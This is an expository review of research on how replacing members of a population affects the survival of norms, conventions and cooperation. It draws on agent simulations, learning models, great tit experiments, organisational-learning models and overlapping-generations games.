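Children learning English often say "goed" instead of "went", because they apply the regular rule to every verb. *General three-state model with biased population replacement* (2014) uses this habit to study what happens when newcomers arrive committed to a rival to the established norm. Each agent knows the irregular form of a verb, the regular form or both. At every step, two agents talk and, with probability *r* (the replacement rate), a child who knows only the regular form replaces a randomly chosen adult.

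Under naming-game rules, the irregular form disappears suddenly as replacement speeds up. A calculation from those rules for a very large population puts the limit at about 0.058 replacements per conversation, at which the average agent takes part in about 34 conversations before it leaves. Just below this limit, 84 per cent of agents still know the irregular form, but just above it the whole population eventually uses only the regular one.

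*General three-state model with biased population replacement* also tested other rules for what speakers and hearers remember after a conversation. It found a gradual transition under one set of rules and no transition under another, even though the newcomers and the way they replaced adults were the same. Whether a norm declines gradually or collapses therefore depends on how agents learn from one another, and an operator can't infer it from the replacement schedule. The sudden loss also shows that a norm can collapse at a threshold without explicit payoffs. It is enough for agents to drop one form when they successfully use the other, because each form then becomes easier to keep as more agents use it.

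### Neural networks at five replacement rates

Dziewoński's bachelor's thesis, *Emergent Communication in Aging Populations* (2025), tested a wider range of replacement rates than the naming games did. Ten neural networks first learned to describe objects to one another. The listener had to pick the right object out of six, so guessing would succeed 16.7 per cent of the time. An untrained agent then replaced the oldest one at a fixed interval, which differed between conditions. Each condition ran for five generations, with three random seeds.

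| Epochs between replacements | Lifespan in epochs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | Above 90% |
| 10 | 100 | About 80% |
| 5 | 50 | 65–70% |
| 2 | 20 | 45–50% |
| 1 | 10 | 30–40% |

Accuracy fell gradually as replacement got faster, with no sign of a sudden collapse. Each new agent temporarily lowered accuracy, and when replacement was rapid, the next one arrived before the population had recovered. Even at the fastest rate, the agents did better than chance.

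The content of the language was much less stable. Dziewoński kept copies of the founders and paired them with later agents. Their accuracy started near 95 per cent and eventually fell to between 25 and 35 per cent at every replacement rate. The decline took longer when replacement was slower, but it looked similar across rates when plotted by generation. Agents replaced every 20 epochs could therefore understand one another more than 90 per cent of the time while using a language that the founders would mostly not have understood.

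This differs from the naming games, where the vocabulary stayed the same, probably because the agents learn differently. Once a word has won in a naming game, no competing words remain. Neural networks keep adjusting their weights even when communication succeeds, and incumbents and newcomers adapt to each other. The drift may therefore be partly due to continued training as well as turnover. Five generations took 50 epochs at the fastest replacement rate and 1,000 at the slowest, and no condition kept the founders in place for comparison.

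A second test has the same problem. It replaced one agent every ten epochs in populations of two to 16 agents, and smaller populations preserved the founders' language better from one generation to the next. But each batch was half of the smallest population and a sixteenth of the largest, and five generations took 100 epochs in the smallest and 800 in the largest. The result doesn't separate the effect of population size from those of batch size and training time.

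Faster learning always protects a norm in the carrier model, but it did not in Dziewoński's populations when agents of all ages learned quickly. With one replacement every ten epochs, their accuracy dropped to about 25 per cent almost at once and later levelled off at 60 to 70 per cent. These agents also chose their words more randomly, which may explain part of the drop. When only young agents learned quickly and chose words more randomly, while older ones learned slowly, accuracy stayed between 70 and 90 per cent and the founders' language lasted much better than in any other condition. Fast learning seems to help newcomers acquire a norm but to make incumbents more likely to abandon it.

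### Prohibitions and duties under the same turnover

A population usually has several norms at once, and some are harder to learn than others. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, tested how long agents must live to pass on different kinds of norm. Their agents collected apples beside a simulated river. Apples grew back faster where more remained and more slowly as the river became polluted, so every agent depended on others limiting their harvest and on someone cleaning the water. Each agent's appearance marked it as a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

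The founders followed two prohibitions and three obligations. One prohibition protected apples from overharvesting, and the other barred agents from taking apples on someone else's territory. Two of the obligations required cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30 per cent dirty and farmers to pay cleaners with apples.

A learner began with a list of 68 possible norms and gave each a low probability. It assumed that the other agents shared a set of norms, and it used Bayes' rule to update the probabilities as it watched them. For instance, if an agent walked past an apple that it would have benefited from eating, a norm against eating that apple became more likely. A learner that watched three experienced agents acquired most of the five norms within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn from reward without a model of the world need millions. The exception was the farmers' duty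 to pay the cleaners, for which the learner's average confidence reached only 0.4. Farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that no such duty existed.

The turnover experiment used six agents, two in each role, with staggered ages. Three of the six knew the norms at the start. Every agent died at the same age, and a "child" with the same role and a low prior for every norm took its place. The researchers varied the replacement rate by changing the lifespan. At a lifespan of 50 steps, one agent died about every eight steps, and at 600 steps, one died every 100. Each condition had 13 runs, and each run covered three generational cycles.

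The prohibition on overharvesting survived even at a lifespan of 50 steps. The three obligations didn't survive reliably even at 600 steps, twice the time in which a single learner had acquired most of the norms from experienced agents, and the population gradually forgot them all. A replacement rate that preserves one norm can therefore be too fast for another, so an operator who checks only the norms that are easy to learn will overestimate how much turnover the population can tolerate.

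Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan identify several likely causes. An agent can obey a prohibition at every step, but a duty to clean the river arises only when the river is dirty. Duties also belonged to particular roles, so a new cleaner could learn its duty only from the one other cleaner, while it could learn the prohibition on overharvesting from all five other agents. If the other cleaner had learned the duty poorly, the newcomer had no better example to follow.

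The last cause is how the agents acted on uncertain beliefs. Every ten steps, each agent drew a new set of norms to follow, including each norm with a probability equal to its belief in it. An agent that dropped a duty midway through the task abandoned the task and went back to collecting apples. If a task spans three draws, an agent 80 per cent sure of the duty finishes it about half the time, and an agent 50 per cent sure finishes it one time in eight. A small loss of confidence thus removes much of the evidence that the next agent has to learn from. In terms of the carrier model, *β* falls as the norm weakens, which makes a complete loss more likely. Duties might survive at much shorter lifespans if agents always finished the tasks they started, but the researchers didn't test this.

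The apparent success of the prohibition may also be partly coincidental. In the earlier experiment, learners found 83 per cent of the five real norms, but only 32 per cent of the norms they came to believe in were real. For example, they inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty, merely because regular cleaning kept it from getting that dirty. Learners can therefore come to believe in a prohibition because nobody happens to do the prohibited thing. A comparison with populations whose founders had no norms would show how much of the apparent transmission came from such coincidences.

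The experiment also assumes that agents are willing to comply. They incurred an internal penalty for breaking any norm they believed in, so learning a norm was enough to make them follow it. The lifespans therefore describe how long agents need to learn and pass on a norm. Self-interested agents could understand the same norm and still break it, so a population of them might lose it at slower turnover. Sanctions, on the other hand, could help a norm survive faster turnover. As Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out, punishment gives newcomers evidence that a norm exists as well as a reason to follow it. This might be especially useful for duties that newcomers rarely see anyone perform.

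### When weak norms cause turnover

All these simulations impose turnover from outside, but in organisations people also leave because the norm of contributing has broken down. Glance, Hogg and Huberman, in *Training and Turnover in Organizations*, built a model in which turnover and the norm affect each other. Employees share their firm's output equally, which puts them in a social dilemma. Managers decide whether to pay for training, which makes contributing employees more productive over time but benefits a competitor if those employees move there.

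Employees tend to stay where their colleagues contribute and leave where their colleagues free-ride. When past stays have been long, managers expect longer stays, so they are more willing to train employees. Free-riding can therefore lead to departures, which reduce training, and less training lowers output and causes more departures. In the model, this decline can partly correct itself, because a failing firm shrinks as people leave and may become small enough for its remaining members to start contributing again.

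Chance can lead industries with identical settings to different levels of output. In two simulations with the same settings, each industry began with four firms of eight employees who all contributed. In one, new firms multiplied, managers never began to train, and total output after 1,000 steps was 140. In the other, the number of firms stayed small long enough for all the managers to begin training, and output reached 1,000. Over 100 runs with these settings, industries with shorter average stays tended to have lower output.

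The researchers didn't set the replacement rate in these runs, so the correlation can't show what slowing turnover alone would do. It also concerns output, which depends on training as well as on how many employees contribute. Not all the replacements are new learners, because an employee who moves between firms keeps part of its training. The 1997 version of *Training and Turnover in the Evolution of Organizations* treats training, like contribution, as a public good, because a firm that doesn't train can still benefit from those that do. In such a system, high turnover may be a result of a failing norm as well as a cause, so an operator who only retains people for longer may not fix what was making them leave.

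## When does replacement free a population from a bad or divided convention?

In the game model of Juul and colleagues, fast turnover can dislodge a bad norm by filling the population with newcomers who don't follow it. Incumbents in that model are as ready to change as newcomers, and they keep the bad norm only because no agent gains by switching alone. Unlike these incumbents, many learners respond less to each new observation the longer they have followed a convention. A population of such learners can keep a poor convention, or stay split between two, long after a change would have benefited everyone. Newcomers have no such history, so even very slow replacement can make a difference.

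### How experience locks agents in

A simple model of this process is the Pólya urn, which holds balls of two colours. Each time a ball is drawn, it is put back along with another of the same colour. The more often a colour is drawn, the more likely it is to be drawn again, and each added ball changes the proportions less as the urn fills.

Suppose an agent chooses between two words, A and B, in proportion to a weight it keeps for each. Both weights start at 1, and a word's weight rises by 1 whenever the agent says or hears that word. If a newcomer hears B once, its probability of saying B rises from 1/2 to 2/3. An incumbent with weights of 1,000 for A and 1 for B says B about once in 1,000 choices, and hearing B once raises that to about twice. It would have to hear B 999 times, without saying or hearing A, before it chose the two words equally often.

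The lock-in is stronger if agents favour the leading word more than in proportion to its weight, for example by raising each weight to a power *α* before comparing them. With *α* = 2, a newcomer that has heard B once says it four times out of five, but hearing B once raises the incumbent's probability of saying it only from one in a million to four in a million.

The exponent also determines whether an agent ever settles on one word. An agent with weights of 2 and 1 has 67 per cent of its weight on the first word. With *α* = 2, it says that word 80 per cent of the time, so the word's share tends to grow until the agent says almost nothing else. With *α* = 1, it says the word 67 per cent of the time, which on average leaves the share unchanged. With *α* = 0.5, it says the word 59 per cent of the time, and the weights drift back towards equality.

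### Populations split into regions

In *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Lipowska and Lipowski (2018) simulated large populations of agents that learn in this way. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker says a word to one of its neighbours, and both add 1 to that word's weight. Each agent speaks once per unit of time on average.

In one simulation, 10,000 agents stood on a square grid and chose between two words with *α* = 2. Almost every agent developed a strong preference for one word, but agents in different regions of the grid preferred different words. These regions barely changed between 1,000 and 10,000 units of time.

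The borders hardly move because, under the model's rules, an established agent is slow to change its word. Suppose an agent has always said B, but three of its neighbours say A and only one says B. In each unit of time it says B once and hears one word, which is A three times out of four. B therefore gains 1.25 in weight on average, and A gains 0.75. A's share of the total weight still rises, and the agent eventually switches, but its total experience must first grow about 17-fold, according to a calculation that ignores chance. That takes another 8,000 units of time if the agent is 500 units old, and another 80,000 if it is 5,000 units old. A newcomer in the same position says both words equally often at first, so A gains 1.25 and B gains 0.75, and the newcomer will probably settle on A.

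Lipowska and Lipowski then added replacement. Whenever the model selects a speaker, there is a probability *p* that a newcomer with all its weights at 1 takes the speaker's place. With *p* = 0.0001, an agent lasts for 10,000 speaking turns on average, and a population of 10,000 loses about one agent per unit of time. Even this low rate made the regions grow steadily. Newcomers tend to adopt the word that most of their neighbours use, so bulges in the borders flatten and small regions shrink. Lipowska and Lipowski compare this to surface tension, which pulls a drop of water into a ball.

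In simulated populations of 40,000, averaged over 20 runs, the width of the regions grew roughly as *t*^0.41, so it doubled each time the elapsed time grew about 5.4-fold. The width was estimated from the share of undecided agents, most of whom live along the borders. The exponent seemed to be the same at every positive replacement probability *p* tested, although regions could still be wider at one rate than at another at any given time. Without replacement, growth was much slower, perhaps only logarithmic. The simulations covered only small values of *p*. At *p* = 0.5, agents would last only two turns on average and could hardly settle on a word, but the simulations don't show where between these values replacement becomes harmful.

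Replacement did not help when *α* was 1. At *p* = 0.001 the regions did not grow, because agents never committed to either word. An *α* above 1 therefore locks incumbents in but also allows newcomers to commit to the word they hear most.

Whether a population needs replacement to reach agreement also depends on who talks to whom. When every agent could talk to every other, the whole population quickly agreed on one word without replacement. The same happened in random networks where agents had ten neighbours on average, but networks where they had two or three stayed divided.

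### A shared but ambiguous language

A population can also agree on a language that works badly. In another version of the model, agents name several objects, and the hearer guesses which object the speaker means. Both agents raise the weight of the word for that object only if the guess is right. With ten objects and 50 available words, 10,000 agents who could all talk to one another settled on one word per object and almost always understood each other. With only 30 words, some words stood for more than one object, and misunderstandings persisted even in long simulations.

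Replacement with *p* = 0.0001 considerably raised the success rate in the 30-word population and led to a clear word for each object. This test compared only one replacement rate with no replacement. On a grid, populations with two objects and ten words hardly changed between 100,000 and 10 million units of time without replacement, but shared regions grew when *p* was 0.00001.

Replacement helps these populations by erasing experience, and as Lipowska and Lipowski point out, forgetting has a similar effect. If an agent reduced all its weights by 1 per cent before adding each new observation, their total could never exceed 100, and each new observation would make up at least 1 per cent of the total. An operator might therefore free a population from a bad convention without replacing any agents. Agents in the naming games of Steels and Kaplan do something similar when they lower the scores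 of competing words. Naming games can reach a common word on a grid without any replacement, so whether a population gets trapped depends on how its agents learn as well as on their positions on the grid.

### Great tits with an inefficient habit

Chimento, Alarcón-Nieto and Aplin (2021), in *Population turnover facilitates cultural selection for efficiency in birds*, tested whether turnover can free animals from an inefficient habit. They gave 18 groups of six wild-caught great tits a box of mealworms with a sliding door. The birds could open the door by pushing it 1 cm from one side or 2 cm from the other. In each group, a trained bird demonstrated the longer push, and for the first 12 days the researchers blocked the shorter one so that the longer one could spread.

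The researchers then unblocked the door and watched the birds for 28 days. Nine groups kept the same members. In the other nine, they replaced two randomly chosen birds every seven days with wild birds that had never seen the box. The replacement fraction was a third, which gives an average stay of about 21 days.

The efficient solution became the more common one in seven of the nine groups with turnover but in only one of the nine without it. If turnover had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 1.5 per cent of the time. Birds in the groups with turnover used the efficient solution 39,815 times and the inefficient one 44,703 times. Birds in the groups without turnover used the efficient solution 1,592 times, 1,466 of them in a single group, and the inefficient one 88,829 times.

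Newcomers did not bring the better solution with them. Birds discovered it independently 13 times in the unchanged groups and eight times in those with turnover, and most of the discoverers were experienced solvers. Only five of the 21 discoverers adopted it permanently. For each day a bird had solved the box the inefficient way before first trying the efficient way, the odds that it would keep the old habit rose by about 44 per cent. The proportion of inefficient solutions it saw other birds use made no clear difference. This suggests that the birds' own habits, as in the urn model, held them back more than a wish to conform did. Newcomers without the habit copied the better solution more readily and so gave others more chances to see it.

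Turnover also had drawbacks. Groups with turnover were slower at the box until after the second replacement, although they were faster on average over the last two weeks. In the final week they took 1.66 seconds per solution, compared with 1.96 in the unchanged groups. One group with turnover lost the ability to open the box, and none of its members rediscovered how. Chimento and colleagues compared one replacement schedule with none, so their experiment can't show whether replacing one bird a week would have brought the same benefit with less risk.

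### How much turnover speeds up change

Dyble and Micheletti (2024), in *Population turnover, behavioral conservatism, and rates of cultural evolution*, built a model inspired by the great tits and did vary the turnover rate. Individuals use an efficient solution, use an inefficient one or know neither. Let *e*, *i* and *n* be the shares of the population in these groups. Everyone starts with the inefficient solution, and turnover replaces individuals of every kind with naive ones at rate *m*. The efficient share then changes as follows:

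d*e*/d*t* = *μi* − *me* + *s*ₑ*ne* + (1 − *c*)(*s*ₑ − *s*ᵢ)*ie*

The first term is discovery, at rate *μ*, and the second is loss through turnover. The third is learning by naive individuals, who copy the efficient solution at rate *s*ₑ when they meet someone who uses it. The last is the net gain from individuals who already have a solution. They can copy in either direction, at rates *s*ₑ and *s*ᵢ, but their conservatism, *c*, makes them ignore most of what they see.

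In the main example, *c* is 0.75, *s*ₑ is 0.5, *s*ᵢ is 0.1 and *μ* is 0.01. A meeting between a naive individual and an efficient one then adds 0.5 to the efficient side, while a meeting between an inefficient individual and an efficient one adds 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. Replacing an inefficient incumbent with a naive newcomer thus makes the next meeting five times as productive. Solving the equations numerically with these values gives the following results:

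| Turnover per step (*m*) | Steps until half use the efficient solution | Share using it in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 19 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 19 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 23 | 60% |
| 0.3 | Never | 40% |

The benefit disappears at about *m* = 0.2. Doubling turnover from 0.05 to 0.1 hardly changes the speed of adoption but reduces the population's long-run use of the efficient solution by a tenth. The solution's long-run share is 1 − *m*/*s*ₑ, as for other norms that spread by contact, so it can keep a majority only if *m* is less than half of *s*ₑ.

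Turnover speeds up adoption only if incumbents are very conservative and turnover is low. Dyble and Micheletti consider this the realistic case, because one step is the time it takes to learn once, perhaps a day or a week, and few animal groups replace a tenth of their members that quickly. But very low turnover also limits the benefit. At *m* = 0.001, only about 2 per cent of the population would be replaced in the 23 steps that adoption takes anyway, so such slow turnover matters only if incumbents almost never change.

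Some animals seem to be that conservative. Dyble and Micheletti cite the Japanese macaques that learned to wash sweet potatoes. Five years after one monkey began doing it, 15 of 19 juveniles had taken up the habit, but only 2 of 11 adults had. The adults who had not learned it in the early years never did.

A great tit that pushes the door from the better side gets its worm sooner whatever the others do, and in the model the efficient solution eventually takes over even without turnover, so neither case involved a tipping point. A convention is harder to replace because a newcomer who adopts a better one alone gains nothing. In the coordination game, the population could escape only when turnover exceeded a threshold.

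Replacing everyone at once avoids this difficulty, since no incumbents remain to coordinate with. Chimento and colleagues describe this in the bluehead wrasse, a reef fish whose mating sites are traditional. After researchers replaced an entire local population, the new fish chose different sites, and a second replacement population chose the same sites as the first replacements. This suggests that the original sites had persisted through tradition and that naive fish consistently prefer other sites, which may be better. But losing a tradition can also mean losing something useful, as happened when the tits forgot how to open the box.

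### Is an intermediate replacement rate best?

Newcomers can also bring new ideas. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organisation of 50 people with a shared code representing its rules and norms. Each person has beliefs about 30 features of the world, each with one of two values, and the code contains beliefs about the same features. People adopt beliefs from the code, and the code is updated with beliefs from people who are right more often than it is. No one observes the world directly.

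As people learn from the code, they come to agree with it. Once everyone agrees, no differing beliefs remain that could correct the code, so any false beliefs in it become permanent. This happens because of uniformity rather than habit, since long-serving members change their beliefs as readily as recruits do.

March varied the probability that each person leaves in a given period and measured the accuracy of the code after 20 periods. Recruits arrived with random beliefs. If people adopted each of the code's beliefs with a probability of 0.9 per period, moderate turnover made the code more accurate. If they learned from it slowly, their beliefs differed from the code's for long enough to improve it even without turnover, and more turnover only made the code less accurate. In both cases, the average person's knowledge fell with turnover because recruits know less than the people they replace.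 The code gains only from the few recruits who happen to be right where it is wrong.

March notes that recruits would be much less useful if their beliefs already resembled the code. Language-model agents that share one network might have a similar weakness, because each newcomer would have much the same preferences as the last.

Later work supports the result, but some of it is not independent. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* (Rodan, 2005) extended the model, building on March's own program, and concluded that low levels of turnover help and reduce the harm from rapid socialisation. *Replicating agent-based models: Revisiting March's exploration–exploitation study* (Chanda and Miller, 2019) found disparities between the published description and the program that produced the results, and warns that a replication that relies on the original program alone can miss them.

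Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, provides a better check, because it derives its results from stated rules. Jo reduced the model to one belief, which is either right or wrong, and solved it exactly for a single agent and a code. Let *p* now be the probability per step that the agent adopts the code's belief, and *q* the probability that the code learns from an agent who is right when it is wrong. With probability *u*, a newcomer with a random belief replaces the agent. If the world never changes, the agent's long-run probability of being right is

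[*p* + (½ − *p*)*u*] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*u*]

With *p* = 0.5 this is 1/(1 + *u*), or 99 per cent at *u* = 0.01, 91 per cent at *u* = 0.1 and 67 per cent at *u* = 0.5. The formula doesn't apply at *u* = 0, where the outcome depends on how the two start. If *q* is also 0.5, and the agent starts right and the code wrong, then in a third of cases the agent gives up the right belief before the code has learned it, and both stay wrong for ever. Never replacing the agent is therefore as bad as replacing it every other step, and the best long-run rate is the smallest one above zero.

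A moderate replacement rate can still be better for an organisation that can't wait. If the agent and the code are both wrong, it takes about 300 steps on average before a newcomer corrects the code at *u* = 0.01, but only about 30 at *u* = 0.1.

Over very short periods, the best replacement rate depends on how quickly the code and the agent learn. Jo also calculated the agent's chance of being right after two steps, again starting with the agent right and the code wrong. If the code learns quickly, no turnover is best. If the code learns slowly and the agent quickly, it is best to replace the agent at every step. With *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.6, the graph is an inverted U with its peak at a rate of 0.42, but that rate raises the agent's chance of being right only from 51 to 52 per cent.

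The case for moderate turnover is stronger in a changing world. In one of March's simulations, each feature of the world had a 2 per cent chance of reversing in each period. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose at first, then fell to chance level, because people who all agreed had no way to correct it. With 10 per cent turnover per period, the code remained moderately accurate. March compared only these two rates in that test, but Jo's solution covers the whole range. With *p* and *q* at 0.5, the best rate is 11 per cent per step if the world has a 1 per cent chance per step of taking a new random value, and rises only to 26 per cent if that chance is 10 per cent. Even at the best rate, knowledge tends to fall as the world becomes less predictable.

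If a population gets stuck without turnover and learns nothing when everyone leaves at once, it follows almost trivially that some intermediate rate is best. The claim that moderate turnover is better than very low turnover is more useful, but it requires further assumptions. Incumbents must be slow to change or too much alike, and newcomers must be able to find or copy something better. Speed must also matter, as it does when there is a deadline or the world is changing. Finally, knowledge must remain after those who hold it leave. March's code stores what former members knew, whereas decision makers in the simulation in *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover* rely on their own previous experience, which leaves with them.

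Members may resist moderate turnover even if it benefits their organisation. In March's model, longer-serving members know more than recruits, and in a changing world they also benefit when recruits correct the code. Each member therefore gains most by staying while others leave, so March expects people to seek tenure for themselves and restrict it for everyone else.

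## How does turnover change the incentive to cooperate?

A self-interested agent that has learned a cooperative norm follows it only if shirking would make it lose more later than it gains now. An agent that is about to leave has little time left in which to suffer those losses, so turnover can weaken a norm even when every agent has learned it.

### Why a known end undermines cooperation

Suppose four people play a public goods game for exactly twelve rounds and then part. In round 12, each does best by contributing nothing, because nobody can reward or punish them afterwards. In round 11, they can foresee that nobody will contribute in round 12 whatever they do now, so they keep their tokens then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round and implies that purely self-interested players never cooperate. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma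 with Ostracism* (1989) starts from this result and shows that a group can avoid it by expelling members who defect.

The backward-induction argument against cooperation assumes a round that is everyone's last. If members leave at different times and are replaced, there is no such round. A member in its final period still has no selfish reason to contribute, but its colleagues do, because they will go on working with one another and with newcomers. *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Cremer, 1986) argues that agents with finite lives cooperate more if they belong to an organisation that outlives them, and that it can be best to give the youngest the hardest tasks. Economists call models of this kind overlapping-generations games. The drop in effort as a member's departure approaches is called the end-of-career effect.

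### A group of four

In this example, each of four members decides every period whether to work or shirk. A member who works loses 1 unit of payoff and produces 2, which all four share equally. The worker's own share is only 0.5, but if all four work, each has a net gain of 1. The norm is that members work in every period except the last of their stay. If anyone shirks earlier, nobody ever works again, a threat known as a grim trigger. Everyone knows the replacement schedule and sees who works.

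Suppose a newcomer replaces the oldest member after each period, so that everyone stays four periods. Three members work at any time, and each of the four receives 1.5. Each worker is left with 0.5 after subtracting 1 for effort. A member who shirks early gets 1 from the other two workers in that period and nothing afterwards.

| Period of stay | Earnings from now on if it works | Earnings from now on if it shirks |
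|---|---|---|
| First | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Second | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Third | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Fourth | 1.0 | 1.5 |

All but the oldest member therefore work. If two newcomers arrive each period instead, everyone stays two periods, and only the newcomers work. A newcomer who works gains nothing at first but receives 1 in the next period, while one who shirks gets 0.5 from the other newcomer's effort and nothing later. If the operator replaces all four members after each period, every period is everyone's last, so nobody works.

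The replacement rate and the batch size rise together in these three cases. Other schedules separate their effects, and the same check of incentives at each age gives these results:

| Members replaced | Share replaced per period | Length of stay | Average share working |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every two periods | 12.5% | 8 periods | 87.5% |
| One every period | 25% | 4 periods | 75% |
| Two every two periods | 25% | 4 periods | 75% |
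| Four every four periods | 25% | 4 periods | 0% |
| Two every period | 50% | 2 periods | 50% |

As long as some members remain after each replacement, the share of members who work depends only on the replacement rate and not on batch size, because each member shirks for one period of its stay. If the whole group is replaced at once, all members share a last period, and cooperation unravels backward from it. But for norms that spread by contact, larger batches did more damage even when some members stayed.

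Faster turnover can also end cooperation altogether if work takes more effort. Suppose working takes 1.6 in effort, which is still less than the 2 it produces. With one replacement per period, a newcomer who works loses 0.1 in each of its first three periods and receives 1.5 in the fourth, for a total of 1.2. It would get only 1 by shirking at once. With two replacements per period, it loses 0.6 and then receives 1, for a total of 0.4. Shirking earns 0.5, so newcomers shirk and no one works.

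*Working and Shirking*, by Dickson and Shepsle, derives the general conditions for groups that replace a fixed number of members every period. It also shows that members of different ages can disagree about how much work the norm should require. The youngest and the oldest always prefer the most demanding norm that the group can sustain, but those in between may not. In the example with a cost of 1.6 and one replacement per period, a member starting its third period expects to earn 1.4 from then on, but would earn 2 if the group let everyone stop working after two periods. A norm that no member would break alone could therefore still lose support in a vote.

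A group may never adopt such a norm, because if everyone expects the others to shirk, shirking is the best choice at every age and under every schedule.

### Long stays and uncertain exits

The end-of-career effect also shrinks as agents stay longer. *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) proved that a group can come close to any mutually beneficial outcome if its members live long enough and overlap for long enough. Results like this are called folk theorems, and *Folk theorems in overlapping generations games* (Smith, 1992) proved several stronger versions.

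*A New Folk Theorem in OLG Games* (Morooka, 2022) uses a construction that gives even a group's oldest members a reason to cooperate. Shortly before a member retires, the others choose whatever actions benefit it most. A member who misbehaves before this final phase begins loses that benefit. The total benefit can be large only if the retiring member overlaps with the others for many periods. Under Kandori's theorem, slow, staggered replacement therefore makes cooperation easier to sustain, but the theorem doesn't give a replacement rate at which cooperation fails.

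In all these models members know when they will leave, but if an operator removes agents at random, none can identify its last period. In the group of four where the effort of working counts as a loss of 1, each member gains 1 per period if everyone always works, while a member who shirks gets 1.5 once and nothing afterwards. A member does at least as well by working if its expected stay is at least 1.5 periods, counting the current one. All four can therefore work at every age if the chance of removal is at most two-thirds per period.

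This holds even if the operator removes all four agents at once, as long as no agent knows when the removal will happen and the successors know whether the norm is intact. Announcing removals in advance would bring back the end-of-career effect.

### What newcomers must know about the past

The threat that sustains cooperation works only if later members know when to carry it out. A game from Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998), in *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, shows how much they need to know. Players take turns, and each decides once whether to cooperate or defect. A player's earnings depend on its own choice and on that of its successor:

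| Player's choice | Successor cooperates | Successor defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 15 |
| Defect | 70 | 30 |

Suppose each player sees the whole history and cooperates only if everyone before it did. A player who breaks a run of cooperation then earns 30 instead of 50. The next player expects its successor to defect whatever it does, so it prefers to punish the defector by defecting too, which earns it 30 instead of 15.

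Now suppose each player sees only the previous choice and copies it. A player who follows a defector is supposed to defect as punishment. But its successor, seeing only the defection, would punish it in turn, leaving it with 30. If it cooperates instead, its successor cooperates too and it earns 50. It therefore cooperates, and the original defector, expecting this, defects and earns 70. The threat of punishment fails because players can't tell someone who broke the norm from someone who enforced it.

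Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, found that when each generation decides whether to support the previous one, even mild limits on what agents know about the past rule out support unless agents randomise their choices. Randomising can sustain support even when agents know little, but it requires them to be indifferent between giving and keeping, so support collapses completely when their preferences have small random differences.

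Later work extends the result to other games. *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory* (Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris, 2013) reports that if a society's memory is finite, equilibria withstand such differences only if agents ignore past events that don't affect their current payoffs, so they don't punish past shirking just because it happened. Yoon (2001) likewise found that cooperation fails in certain classes of games if entrants observe only recent history.

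In the group of four, a newcomer needs to know whether the others are still cooperating, because it loses 0.5 if it works after they have stopped. Incumbents can tell it, but everyone who witnessed an event has left after four periods with one replacement per period, or after two periods with two. Unless there is a record, the group then depends on what members tell their successors. *Organizations and overlapping generations games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 2004) studies organisations in which each entrant knows the past only from its predecessor's account.

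### Paying for the misconduct of earlier members

A grim trigger also punishes members who have done nothing wrong. Once someone in the group of four has shirked early, everyone who joins later enters a group where nobody works, even after the offender has left.

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) describes a similar trap in groups whose members depend on the trust of outsiders. Outsiders know only part of each member's record, so they also judge it by the group's past conduct. A newcomer to a distrusted group gains little from honesty because few outsiders will trust it anyway. The newcomer may therefore behave as badly as its elders did, which confirms the distrust and passes it on to the next newcomer. Tirole calls this the elders' "original sin" and shows that it can harm new members long after the elders have left.

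Replacing the members of a corrupt department one at a time may therefore not end the corruption, even though everyone originally involved eventually leaves. In the earlier models of bad conventions, turnover helped by removing agents with entrenched habits. Here the obstacle is others' expectations of the group, which can outlast its members. However, Tirole also derives conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation.

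### Overlapping groups in the laboratory

*Birth, death and public good provision* (Duffy and Lafky, 2015) reports the clearest experimental comparison. Groups of four students played the public goods game described earlier, with the same returns but 100 tokens per player per period. Eight groups kept the same members for 12 periods. In eight others, a newcomer replaced one member every three periods for 36 periods. Most members of these groups also stayed 12 periods, although some at the start and end of a session stayed for less time. The replacement fraction was a quarter, and the replacement rate was about 8 per cent per period.

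Newcomers knew how the turnover worked and how long they would stay, but not what anyone had contributed before they arrived. Players in both treatments began by contributing nearly half of their tokens. By period 12, the fixed groups gave 5 per cent and the overlapping groups still gave 26 per cent. The overlapping groups were down to 21 per cent in period 27 and 11 per cent in period 36. On average, contributions fell by about 2.9 percentage points per period in the fixed groups and 0.7 in the overlapping ones.

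Much of this difference may reflect the mix of ages. Members of the fixed groups gave 22.5 per cent on average over their 12 periods. A group with members at every stage of their stay would remain near that average even if turnover changed nobody's behaviour. The overlapping groups averaged 26.5 per cent over all 36 periods, which is not significantly different from the fixed groups' average.

Comparing players at the same stage of their stay gives better evidence that turnover affected behaviour. In the last period of a 12-period stay, members of overlapping groups gave 16 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in the fixed groups. Contributions in the overlapping groups also fell about half as fast over a stay.

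These results don't closely match the theory of trigger strategies. Both treatments had a known end, so self-interested players should have contributed nothing in either. Players also reduced their contributions gradually instead of contributing fully until their last period and then stopping. Duffy and Lafky suggest that older members reciprocated the generosity of newcomers, who expected the group to give about half of its tokens no matter when they joined. Members did tend to give more after others had given more. Older members did not give more in a period just because a newcomer had arrived, so a sense of a fresh start probably doesn't explain the difference between the treatments.

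Duffy and Lafky compared only one replacement schedule with no replacement, and left the effect of replacement frequency to future work. They expect very fast turnover to resemble encounters between strangers and very slow turnover to resemble a fixed group. If so, cooperation might peak at some intermediate rate, but that rate can't be determined from their experiment.

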